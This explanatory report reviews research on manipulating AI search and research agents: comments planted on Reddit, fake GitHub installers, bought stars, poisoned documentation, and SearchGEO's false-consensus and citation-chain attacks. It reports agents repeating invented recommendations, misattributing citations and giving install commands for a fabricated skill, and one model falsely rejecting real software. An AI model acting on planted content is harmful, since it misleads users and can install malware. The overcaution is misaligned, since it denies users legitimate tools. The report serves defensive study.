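A deep-research agent can run dozens of searches for one report, so different questions might lead it to different pages. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract, choosing antivirus software and finding brunch in Detroit. They started with 16 questions and had a language model reword each one ten times. They picked the topics at random from a collection they had built around requests for advice, which tend to bring up community discussions, so the results don't describe web searches in general.

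Their measure of how often a page comes back is called recurrence:

recurrence = questions for which the agent retrieves the page ÷ all questions on the topic

If an agent retrieves a Reddit thread for 8 of the 11 brunch questions, the thread's recurrence is 8/11, or 0.73. One page, a YouTube video, reached the maximum of 1 because OmniThink retrieved it for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba or a Dyson vacuum cleaner was better.

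Zhang and colleagues also counted how many of the retrieved pages held user-generated content (UGC), which members of the public can post. They called a UGC page recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic.

| System | Pages retrieved | Share from UGC sites | Reddit's share of UGC pages | Recurring UGC pages | Most questions sharing one UGC page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
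| Co-STORM | 2,200 | 16.7% | 70.7% | 54 | 13 |
| STORM | 5,007 | 18.7% | 66.1% | 163 | 16 |
| OmniThink | 1,043 | 23.4% | 53.7% | 40 | 11 |

Some pages came up for far more than the two-question minimum. STORM's most common page came up for 16 questions on one topic. Only topics with 22 or 33 questions were large enough for that, so the page's recurrence was between 0.48 and 0.73.

A stranger could not have changed all of these pages. The researchers counted every page on eight platforms as user-generated content (UGC), including pages on YouTube and Medium, where visitors can comment on someone else's video or article but can't rewrite it. Wikipedia, which does let visitors rewrite pages, rarely appeared, as one would expect for questions about brunch and dating apps. Wikipedia and four other platforms together made up at most 8.6% of any system's UGC pages, or less than 2% of all the pages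 retrieved.

The number of recurring user-generated pages varied widely by topic. STORM found 36 for 22 questions about Amazon's customer service and cancelling Amazon Prime, but only one for 22 questions about weight-loss supplements. The other two systems found none for weight loss. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate those search results.

Co-STORM and STORM also shared 37 of the 181 recurring pages that either of them found, so one comment on a shared page could reach users of both. All three systems searched Google through a service called Serper, which may partly explain the overlap and Reddit's prominence. According to PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026), Reddit changed its rules for crawlers in July 2024, leaving Google as the only search engine able to index its recent content. An agent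 that uses a different search engine may see much less of Reddit.

For commercial products, the researchers could see only the pages that the final reports cited. Of the 5,157 citations from Gemini Deep Research, 623 (12.1%) were to sites with user-generated content, and about 7% were to Reddit alone. The o4-mini version of OpenAI's deep-research model cited such sites in three of 748 citations (0.4%) and never cited Reddit.

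An agent can read a page and be influenced by it without citing it, so this difference doesn't show that OpenAI's model never read Reddit. The result also covers only one of the company's products. Zhang and colleagues mention an industry analysis of more than four billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity.

### A comment that nobody posted

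The researchers considered it unethical to publish false recommendations on the live web, so they built GeoStorm, a simulation that sits between the agent and the search service. The agent writes its own queries, and the service returns real results. If those results include a page the researchers have chosen as a target, GeoStorm adds the planted text to that page's entry before the agent sees it. Otherwise, the agent sees the original results. This makes the test more realistic than one that forces a planted page into every set of results.

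In the main test, the agent received only search snippets, and the planted text was a sentence of about 13 words. One sentence recommended Sol Azteca, a nonexistent restaurant, for authentic Mexican food near Austin. GeoStorm added it to the snippet for a thread in a Reddit community about Austin food, and the researchers asked Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near the city.

Without the sentence, Co-STORM's report recommended real restaurants, including Matt's El Rancho, Suerte and El Naranjo. With it, the report still praised Matt's El Rancho, but added that Sol Azteca was "highly recommended" for people who wanted authentic Mexican food, citing the Reddit thread. A reader would have had to open the thread to learn that the recommendation came from one anonymous comment.

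In another run, OmniThink received the full thread with a longer advertisement at the end. Its report put Sol Azteca first and described it as consistently praised by locals. The report cited the websites of Suerte and Matt's El Rancho, two real competitors, for this passage, although the claim came from the Reddit thread. Someone who checked those citations would find neither support for the claim nor any sign of where it came from.

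GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, wrote the reports in all three systems. A newer model might be more likely to reject an unfamiliar name, or it might be better at picking a relevant detail out of a long page, but these results can't show which.

The researchers also had an advantage that a real outsider might lack. They had a language model tailor the original advertisements to 80% of the questions on each topic, then shorten the advertisements. They describe WARP as an attack that doesn't require knowing the user's wording, but the model had been given most of the wordings used in the test. Thirteen words leave little room to match particular questions, so the advantage probably matters less for the short texts than for the long ones.

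### How often the reports named the invention

The table gives the results of the snippet test. In the first four rows, the researchers added text to one page. In the last two, they added it to as many as three pages, or to every page that came up from the same community, such as a subreddit.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cites the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
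| Mention, given exposure | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| **Mention, overall** | **30.7%** | **37.1%** | **21.7%** |
| Mention overall, up to three pages | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Mention overall, whole community | 40.7% | 51.4% | 20.0% |

The overall mention rate is the exposure rate times the mention rate after exposure. For Co-STORM, 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The other two columns also fit this formula, apart from rounding.

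The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the planted text. In the results table, this range is the share of reports that mentioned the invention when the agent had retrieved the altered page. The overall mention rate was 22% to 37%, and the overall citation rate was 34% to 61%. Help Net Security's *Using Reddit to manipulate AI search results is surprisingly easy* and Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* both described the range correctly.

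Even the overall rates may not cover all 176 questions. Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the runs to which they had assigned a target page. The percentages fit 39 mentions in 127 runs for Co-STORM and 53 in 143 for STORM. OmniThink's three-page percentages fit a total of only 61 runs. This is probably because the researchers chose a separate target for each question, from the recurring pages the agent had retrieved for it in an earlier run without planted text, and left out questions with no such page. An earlier version of the paper describes this method in one passage but says in another that a single page was chosen for the whole topic.

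If the researchers did choose pages question by question, the exposure rates measure only how often an agent finds the same page again when it repeats a question. Co-STORM's rate of 60.6% would mean that it did so about three times in five. That fits the researchers' explanation that agents sometimes miss the page because they write different queries each time and search rankings change.

It would also mean that the planted text was on different pages for different questions within a topic, so no single comment produced the rates in the table. Counting the omitted questions as failures would lower the mention rate to about 22% for Co-STORM, 30% for STORM and 7% for OmniThink. I reconstructed these figures from rounded percentages, but they are probably closer than the table's rates to what an attacker could expect across a whole topic.

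A real attacker would also have less information than Zhang and colleagues, who chose targets from the agents' own search records. An outsider would have to rely on an ordinary search engine, which may point to a different page.

### Snippets and full threads

The snippet test assumes that the search engine shows the planted sentence. The Reddit threads in the study were typically around 1,000 words long, so a search engine could return the thread but quote another part of it. If it quoted the planted sentence one time in five, Co-STORM's overall mention rate would fall from 30.7% to about 6%. The true share could be lower than one in five, or it could be higher, especially if the sentence closely resembles what people search for.

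A second test avoids this problem by giving the agents whole threads from a Reddit archive. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads, and each system then selected text as usual. But these three systems can't open Reddit threads by default, so the test better reflects products that have their own access to Reddit.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
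| Exposure, snippets | 66.1% | 87.5% | 78.7% |
| Exposure, full threads | 35.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Mention given exposure, snippets | 61.9% | 52.4% | 41.7% |
| Mention given exposure, full threads | 52.5% | 40.6% | 29.7% |
| Mention overall, snippets | 40.9% | 45.8% | 32.8% |
| Mention overall, full threads | 18.8% | 30.7% | 18.3% |

The range of 30% to 53% is the mention rate after exposure in this three-thread test. The abstract again calls it a citation rate, and attributes it to poisoning "an entire subreddit".

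Zhang and colleagues conclude that full threads dilute the planted text without neutralising it. They compare the result with the one-page snippet test, which makes Co-STORM look unaffected (52.5% against 50.6%). The three-page snippet test, used in the table, is a fairer comparison. Against that test, the mention rate after exposure was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with full threads, and the overall rate was lower by between a third and a little over half. The planted text was still surprisingly effective, given that it made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of the words the systems retrieved.

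Co-STORM's drop in exposure is odd, because giving an agent more of a page shouldn't make a search engine less likely to return that page. Co-STORM's exposure and citation rates are identical in every test, which suggests that the researchers counted exposure in this system only when the text had entered its store of notes. The system's limit of 1,000 words per turn could easily have cut off text at the end of a long thread. If this explanation is right, Co-STORM's mention rate after exposure is higher than it would be under the definition used for the other systems.

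The advertisement appeared at the end of the thread, the least favourable position. A comment nearer the top might have been more effective, particularly in Co-STORM.

### Why the three systems differed

STORM had the highest exposure, probably because it searches the most. It researches each question from three perspectives, with three rounds of questions for each, so it has several chances to find the same page. It retrieved about 28 pages per question, compared with about 12 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink.

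In Co-STORM, several simulated experts discuss the question, and anything that one of them cites goes into the notes for the report. One citation is enough to keep a planted sentence in those notes until the end. OmniThink has no such discussion and instead selects the three best-matching pieces of text for each section.

Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's lower mention rate to this selection step. That may be true of snippets, but it fits the full-thread test less well. In that test, OmniThink cited the altered thread in 75.7% of exposed runs but named the invention in only 29.7%. The planted text often passed the selection step, but the writing model then left it out. The researchers acknowledge that the writing step was the main obstacle in this test.

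The planted sentence's share of the retrieved words explains little about how often an agent named the inventions. In the one-page snippet test, the sentence made up about 3.1% of the words OmniThink retrieved and only 0.1% of those Co-STORM retrieved, yet Co-STORM named the inventions more often.

Lengthening the planted text made a difference only up to about one full sentence. The researchers tested seven lengths of text promoting an invented service that helped people cancel Comcast's Xfinity internet, using questions about Xfinity. For four of those lengths, the table shows how often agents mentioned the service after being exposed to the text.

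| Approximate length | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 words | 15.4% | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| 13 words | 72.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 21 words | 100% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| 131 words | 100% | 76.2% | 50.0% |

When the planted text was eight words long, the systems usually cited the altered page but didn't name the service, perhaps because the text was too short to explain what the service was. Making the text longer than 21 words didn't clearly make it more effective.

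These percentages come from few runs. OmniThink's figures are consistent with eight exposed runs at each length, so a single report could change its rate by 12.5 points. The main snippet test used the same topic and text length, and its rates were 41.2% for Co-STORM, 43.5% for STORM and 61.5% for OmniThink. Co-STORM's rate differed by 31 points between these two nearly identical tests, so smaller differences between lengths or topics may be due to chance.

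In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, says these systems tend to treat similarity to the question as a stand-in for accuracy, so a brief snippet that resembles the question can be especially convincing. This explanation is plausible, but the length test doesn't establish it, because the longer texts also gave the model more information about the service.

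### Topics where the attack did poorly

Mention rates differed widely between topics, which a single average doesn't show. The next table gives the rates after exposure in the one-page snippet test for eight of the 11 topics.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7% | 100% | 45.0% |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 72.7% | 81.8% | 40.0% |
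| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Mexican food near Austin | 62.5% | 27.3% | 50.0% |
| Cryptocurrency investments | 30.0% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Roomba or Dyson vacuum cleaner | 14.3% | 18.2% | No exposure |
| Supplements for building muscle | No exposure | No exposure | 0% |
| Supplements for weight loss | No exposure | No exposure | No exposure |

The planted text had little or no effect on reports about weight-loss supplements and cryptocurrency, for different reasons. No agent received the planted text about weight loss, so the result doesn't show how the model would have treated it. On cryptocurrency, the agents received the text, but their reports seldom named the invented BananaCoin.

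Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was more sceptical of an unknown investment than of an unknown towing company. They could be right, but there is little evidence either way. The cryptocurrency percentages could come from as few as ten exposed runs for Co-STORM (three mentions), seven for STORM (none) and nine for OmniThink (two).

The one cryptocurrency example the researchers print also shows how the simulation differs from a real attack. GeoStorm added the sentence to the snippet for a Medium blog post, and Co-STORM's report then described BananaCoin as an emerging option. On the real site, only the blogger could have edited the post. A stranger could have left a response beneath it, but the search engine might never have shown that response.

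A simpler explanation for the vacuum-cleaner questions is that the user asks which of two models is better, so the agent has little reason to name a third. Users asking about restaurants or dating apps want a list, and the agent can easily add another name to it.

OmniThink's lack of exposure on this topic is harder to explain, because it had earlier retrieved the same video for all 11 of the topic's questions. Search results may have changed before the attack runs, or the researchers may have chosen a different page. Either way, frequent retrieval in one set of runs didn't guarantee exposure in the next.

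### Questions about experimental supplements

Health questions may be less safe than the near-total failure on supplements suggests. In the revised version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested a different kind of health question and got a more worrying result.

The researchers collected Reddit posts in which people were deciding whether to take a particular substance, how much to take, or whether they could combine it with something else. The substances were mainly experimental peptides (short chains of amino acids) and drugs that some people take in the hope of living longer, many with little formal evidence behind them. A language model turned each post into a question that someone might ask a research agent, producing 460 questions. The planted text was a personal story about switching from the substance in the question to a supposedly better one that the researchers had invented.

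The agent received the planted text for 21.5% of the questions, and its reports named the invented substance for 10%. If each question was run once, those are about 99 and 46 runs. The planted text reached the agent much less often than in the main test, but when it did, the agent named the substance nearly half the time, about as often as Co-STORM named invented items in general.

In one report, Co-STORM made a planted anecdote look like a survey result. In the clean version, it wrote that 19% of users on a drug-review site had found a medicine ineffective. With the planted text, it added that some of those users had switched to alternatives such as the invented substance. The percentage came from the reviews, but the claim about switching came from a single planted comment.

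The contrast with the weight-loss questions probably arises because many established sites publish advice on weight-loss supplements, while few cover the dosage of an obscure peptide, so a search about the peptide is more likely to turn up Reddit. The test may also overstate exposure somewhat, because its questions began as Reddit posts, and a search for a reworded post could easily lead back to the original discussion or one like it.

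Ten per cent is still a high rate for a substance that doesn't exist, when the person asking may be about to inject something. However, the researchers say these reports "recommend" the compound, which slightly overstates a result based on counting mentions of its name.

### What Reddit's moderators reported

GeoStorm skips the placement stage. It adds text even to pages that no longer accept comments, and no moderator sees the addition. If moderators removed half of such comments before a search engine picked them up, the mention rates would also fall by half, but nobody has measured what share they actually remove.

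The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, say that companies are already trying to influence AI answers. In late May 2026, they announced that they would no longer allow new standalone posts about peptides or hormone replacement therapy, though people could still discuss both in weekly threads. The community has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*.

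In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators explained that "companies are using us for AEO" (answer-engine optimisation, another name for generative engine optimisation). They also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and a flood of AI-written posts.

Moderators told 404 Media that ordinary word-of-mouth recommendations bothered them less than coordinated campaigns. In these campaigns, they said, someone asks a broad question that attracts many replies, and brand names then appear among the replies as though by chance. According to TechSpot's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, the accounts often have histories that make them look like normal users, and some belong to real people whom companies pay or reward. One moderator said that spotting these accounts had come to depend on recognizing patterns, and worried about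 punishing innocent members.

This is good evidence that covert marketing is a problem on r/biohackers, because moderators see many posts and can check an account's history. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the moderators gave no count of the campaigns and can't see whether a post changed ChatGPT's or Google's answers. Most covert advertisers on Reddit would also have reason to post even if only people read it.

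An example that a moderator later sent to 404 Media shows the difficulty. A user asked for advice about high cholesterol and included screenshots from a dose-tracking app, then added a link to the app after other members had replied. The moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and that bots had written some of the comments. The link was at least as useful for attracting human customers as for influencing a chatbot.

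Zhang and colleagues write that a medical-supplements community changed its moderation practices after early publicity about their work, citing 404 Media's report on r/biohackers. The dates make that sequence doubtful. The researchers posted their paper on 22 May, according to Search Engine Land, and the moderators announced their ban only a few days later. 404 Media reported on the ban on 3 June and covered the Cornell study about a week after that. The moderators could have seen the paper in those first few days, but they attributed the ban to spam in their own community.

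Reddit responded that it has fought spam and fake accounts for 20 years. It told 404 Media that it uses automated systems to detect coordinated manipulation and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove there is a human behind them. These measures may help against networks of bots, but they would do little about one comment from a person with a normal account.

Tingwei Zhang, the paper's first author, told 404 Media that moderators can't easily tell a planted recommendation from a genuine one. People go to a food forum to recommend restaurants, and a moderator can hardly forbid a comment because it might influence an AI. He thinks the AI companies should solve the problem. They could stop their agents from reading sites like Reddit. This blocks the attack, but it also deprives the agents of the first-hand experience that makes those sites useful.

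Triedman sees agents as leaving volunteer moderators to judge sources. An agent that treats a popular thread as reliable depends on the thread's moderators having removed the bad comments, and companies that want to influence the agent are adding to the moderators' work.

The ban on r/biohackers is also incomplete. It stops new standalone posts, but older threads remain online, as PPC Land points out. Those threads have had time to become popular, and WARP needs only a comment on one of them.

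## Planted repositories and documentation on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers publish and develop software. Each project has a repository that holds its code and usually a README, which explains what the software does and how to install it. Web agents can cite READMEs, and coding agents, which write and run programs, often read them before starting work.

Anyone with an account can open a public repository and write what they like in its README. On most public projects, they can also open an issue (a discussion thread about a bug or request) or comment on an existing one. To change a file in someone else's repository, they have to submit a pull request, which takes effect only if a maintainer accepts it. Most Wikipedia edits go live before anyone reviews them, so a stranger will usually find it harder to alter a project's README than a Wikipedia article.

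Some of that review may be light. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 33,097 pull requests written by coding agents. Among those with a final decision, maintainers merged 81.1% of the ones that touched documentation and 75.0% of the ones that changed only code. The gap is small, and it may exist because documentation is easier to get right.

GitHub looks for malware and spam, and scans public repositories for leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys. It doesn't routinely judge whether documentation is accurate or fair. Maintainers can check this in their own projects, but nobody independent reviews a stranger's new repository.

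A false line in a README can give the user a wrong answer, as a false sentence on Wikipedia can, but it can also put an attacker's program on the user's computer, because READMEs contain installation commands and installing a package can run its code immediately. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) point out that a developer might notice a misspelled name or an unfamiliar web address before pressing enter. If a coding agent has permission to run commands automatically, the developer loses that chance to check.

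### A fake installer in Bing's AI answer

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that first appeared in November 2025 and took its current name around the end of January 2026. It quickly collected hundreds of thousands of stars, GitHub's version of likes. *Malware, from the Outside!* describes how criminals exploited this popularity in February 2026. Huntress, the security firm that published it, handled one of the infections.

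A malware victim searched Bing for "OpenClaw Windows". The top suggestion, in Bing's AI answer, linked directly to a newly created GitHub repository that offered a Windows installer. The repository belonged to a GitHub organisation with a plausible name, and its code came largely from a genuine Cloudflare project. The malware was in a separate download unrelated to the code, so inspecting only the code would not have revealed it.

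The installer put several information stealers on the computer, along with GhostSocks, which routes criminals' internet traffic through the victim's machine. A login with a stolen password can then appear to come from the real owner. Security software quarantined many of the malicious files. The README's instructions for Mac users led to a different information stealer.

Huntress learned of the infection on 9 February, isolated the computer and reported the repositories and accounts. GitHub removed them within eight hours, but malicious repositories in the campaign had been available since 2 February. A near copy of the fake installer appeared the day after the removal. Huntress also found two other organisations offering similar installers, one with a repository dating from December, and reported all three to GitHub.

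The account behind the Windows installer had earlier opened an issue on the official OpenClaw repository to advertise another project. After that issue was closed, the same advertisement appeared again, and an OpenClaw team member closed it as spam. The team could keep the advertisement off its own project but could not control what the account published elsewhere on GitHub.

Huntress concludes that hosting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's AI results. Its screenshot is good evidence that Bing linked to the repository, but doesn't show why. GitHub's reputation probably helped. The newness of the software and the close match between the repository's name and the search may have helped too. IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026) reports a similar explanation for why people fall for such installers: they are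 still catching up with new software and may turn to unproven packages that look legitimate. Huntress thought the attack would very likely have caught other users if it hadn't reported the repository and GitHub hadn't acted so quickly. Huntress doesn't say how many people ran the installer before the removal.

### When a recommendation includes an install command

In the Bing case, a person decided to run the installer. An agent that recommends software could go further and supply the command, or run it. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested the first of these possibilities in a side experiment to SearchGEO. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested black-hat SEO.)

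The experiment concerned skills, which are add-ons that give an assistant such as OpenClaw new abilities. The researchers wrote ten high-stakes scenarios in which a user wanted an OpenClaw skill, such as one for booking travel without supervision. They gave the models either real search results or results that included three planted pages, all recommending the same invented skill. The pages imitated different kinds of source to create a false consensus. A further test applied the same method to 18 cases, six each for OpenClaw, Anthropic Skills and another assistant, Hermes Agent.

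| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean results: rejected OpenClaw or its skills | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Clean results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Planted pages, OpenClaw: accepted the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planted pages, three ecosystems: accepted the invented skill | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

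The paper's introduction gives 17 of 18 for both GPT models, but the detailed results show 16 for GPT-5.5. In all ten OpenClaw attack cases, GPT-5.4-mini's answer included the exact command to install the invented skill. If an attacker had published malware under that name, a user who followed the answer would have installed it.

This is surprising because GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's target in only 0.8% of attacked cases in SearchGEO's main experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT models rely heavily on what they learned in training, since they search relatively little. That would help with established products like password managers, but much less with add-ons for an assistant that is only months old. The skill experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

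Claude failed in a different way, which the researchers call false rejection. OpenClaw is real, so a user who is told it is fabricated is misinformed and loses access to a legitimate tool. They may then look for it elsewhere and find a fake installer. Some caution was reasonable, since Huntress warns that even a genuine OpenClaw installation holds passwords and access keys that malware could steal. The researchers counted an answer as a rejection if it dismissed the software as either fabricated or unsafe, so some of the eight rejections may be easier to defend than others.

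Claude's attack success rate of zero doesn't show that it can tell a real skill from an invented one. A model that never recommended any software would also score zero, and Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten clean cases.

The rejections seem to depend partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed four scenarios so that the skill would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw but still failed to give a useful answer in three. Claude also made no false rejections in three clean cases about Hermes Agent or eight about other developer tools, so unfamiliarity with agent software in general probably doesn't fully explain the rejections.

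All these samples are small. Even if the ten scenarios were a random sample of users' requests, eight rejections would be consistent with a true rejection rate of about 49% to 94%. For 17 acceptances out of 18, the range would be about 74% to 99%. The difference between the models under attack is much too large to be due to chance, but Chen and colleagues say that they tested a mechanism and can't estimate how common the problem is. They also guaranteed that the planted pages appeared in the results, and used invented web pages rather than live GitHub repositories.

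### Bought stars

People often use stars to judge unfamiliar software, and there is a market in fake ones. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for them in public activity records from July 2019 to December 2024. Their program, StarScout, looked for two patterns:

- Low activity: an account stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and then does nothing else. The program counted these stars only when a repository had at least 50 of them.
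- Lockstep: a group of at least 50 accounts stars the same group of at least ten repositories, with each repository receiving stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days.

The program flagged 6.0 million stars, about 1.8% of the 326 million in the records. A repository can have fake stars that nobody bought for it, because the accounts that give them may also star popular projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore suspected a campaign only if a repository gained more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month and these made up over half of that month's stars. Suspected fakes also had to make up more than 10% of all the repository's stars. These criteria identified 18,617 repositories. In July 2024, the peak month, about one in six of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

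By January 2025, 90.42% of the 18,617 repositories suspected of having fake stars had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5.03% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This difference supports the detection method, although a deletion doesn't prove that any particular star was fake. The researchers note that even 99% precision would mean wrongly accusing about 180 repositories. The names of the deleted repositories often suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that most were probably disguised malware.

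Fake stars seem to have little effect on how many people star a repository. In He and colleagues' statistical model, a 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, but about 0.04% fewer in later months. These are correlations, and owners who buy stars may differ from others in ways that also affect their real star counts.

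Shen and Sood avoided that problem with an experiment in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). In 2023 they took 622 new Python packages with public GitHub repositories and randomly chose 100 to receive extra stars. People they knew starred all 100, and the researchers bought another 50 stars each for 25 of them. Compared with the control group, the median repository gained 19 more stars if none were bought for it and 69 more if some were. Three months later, Shen and Sood found no discernible effect on downloads by people or on activity in the repositories. The experiment was too small to detect a few extra installations, which could be all an attacker needs, and buying more stars might have worked.

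Neither study tested whether stars affect what agents choose, and there doesn't seem to be a direct test elsewhere. Stars could affect these choices indirectly, because some sites that list skills for agents use a repository's stars to estimate a skill's popularity, according to *From Registry to Repository* (2026). *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model it tested used only 32 to 39 different code libraries across hundreds of tasks. If a model keeps choosing familiar libraries, a new library's stars may have little effect, but the study didn't vary star counts. Researchers could test this by showing an agent two invented packages with similar documentation and randomly assigning the higher star count to one of them.

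### Changes to existing documentation

No study appears to have measured whether a subtle edit to an established project's documentation changes what coding agents do. The closest studies test false or dangerous instructions, whose effects are easier to score than those of a README that makes one library sound slightly better than another.

Bagmar and Saraf built Python projects with altered setup files and asked agents to install them. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program through which the model runs commands. The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings of package names, but almost all of them missed changes that directed downloads to an untrusted package source. Detection also depended heavily on the harness. For one attack, changing only the harness reduced detection from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30.

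Bagmar and Saraf used newly copied projects that they had written themselves. They argue that a merged pull request would expose agents to the same danger, but they didn't measure it separately. An attacker who used a pull request would also have to get the change past a maintainer.

Another test involved Context Hub, a collection of programming documentation for coding agents. Contributors submit documents through GitHub pull requests, and agents fetch them after maintainers approve them. LAP's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes 240 isolated runs with a poisoned document, across three models. Claude Haiku added a nonexistent package to the project in every run and never warned the user. The tester, Mickey Shmueli, develops a competing product, as Beauceron Security's *Context Hub vulnerable to supply chain attacks, says tester* notes, so an independent repeat would be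 useful. According to SC Media, he told The Register that documentation changes to Context Hub were merged quickly, but the 240 runs did not measure how often maintainers would approve a poisoned document.

*ImportSnare* (2025) measured how much poisoned documentation an attack needed in a closed database. For one widely used Python library, the attack became more successful once poisoned documents exceeded 3% of those mentioning the library, or about 0.01% of the whole database. As with PoisonedRAG, the result doesn't show how often a web agent would find such a document on GitHub.

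*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) also examined planted text on GitHub itself, but it studied hidden instructions rather than slanted documentation. It found that 44% of the attacks targeted repositories belonging to six major vendors. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed, six had more than 10,000 stars and 12 had fewer than ten, so a high star count doesn't mean that nobody has tried to plant text in a project.

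Coding agents also write documentation, including the files that tell other agents how to work on a project. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* found 692 pull requests that changed one such file, AGENTS.md. An agent that accepted a planted recommendation could copy it into this kind of file, and later agents would read it as part of the project's instructions.

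## What models do when planted pages are among their results

The test with invented OpenClaw skills was a side experiment. In the main part of SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues asked 13 models for ordinary recommendations and added planted pages to the search results. The 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology, covered subjects such as diabetes supplements, investment funds, tenants' rights and password managers. For each question, the researchers invented something for the planted pages to promote.

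Each model answered every question seven times, once with untouched results and once under each of six attacks. That made 308 runs per model, 264 of them under attack. An attack counted as successful if the answer recommended the invention, even with a caveat such as advice to see a doctor first. After the researchers corrected one misjudged case, none of the answers in the 572 clean runs recommended the invention.

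The experiment assumed that an attacker could get planted pages to the top of the search results. For each question, a program stored ten real Google results and replaced the top one or top three with planted entries. It treated the agent's first search as the one the attacker had targeted, whatever the query, and also included planted entries in the results of later searches on the same subject. Only clearly different searches went to the live web and returned no planted entries.

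The planted pages may have had another advantage because they sometimes competed with much less detailed text. Paywalls and blocking left only a snippet in about 30% of the stored real results.

### What the planted pages imitated

The table gives the success rate of each attack, averaged over the 13 models.

| Attack | What the model received | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | A harmless-looking page with invisible text telling the model to promote the product | 0.3% |
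| Hidden claims | The same page, with invisible false evidence instead of instructions | 2.4% |
| Mismatched snippet | A snippet praising the product, above a neutral page that never mentions it | 1.2% |
| False authority | One page posing as an expert or institutional source | 14.2% |
| False consensus | Three different kinds of page that separately recommend the product | 24.8% |
| Citation chain | An apparent authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% |

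Hidden text rarely worked, and eight of the 14 successes with hidden claims came from Gemini 3 Flash alone. On that model, hidden instructions succeeded for only one question out of 44, although they were hidden in the same places as the claims. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to safety training, which has taught models to refuse instructions in web pages. Eight successes against one is weak evidence for this explanation. The success of the last three attacks, which contained no instructions, is stronger evidence.

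The result for mismatched snippets seems surprising given the Reddit experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which one sentence in a snippet was enough to get an invention named in 38% to 51% of the reports exposed to it. But the agents in that experiment saw only the snippet, while the SearchGEO models usually also received a page that did not support it. Zhang and colleagues also used an older model and counted any mention of the name as a success.

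The citation chain makes one claim look like three, much as Stoner's website and Wikipedia paragraph made one look like two. It worked better than false consensus on nine of the 13 models and equally well on two. Chen and colleagues emphasize the two models on which it did worse, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and suggest that an explicit claim of authority may prompt a model to check. The margins were three questions and one question out of 44, so these two results could easily be due to chance.

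### Differences between models

The results depended more on the model than on the subject. For the most resistant models, the model also mattered more than the type of attack. The "all attacks" column below includes the three attacks that rarely worked.

| Model | All attacks | False authority | False consensus | Citation chain | Searches per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3 |
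| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% | 1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% | 1.3 |
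| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 1.6 |
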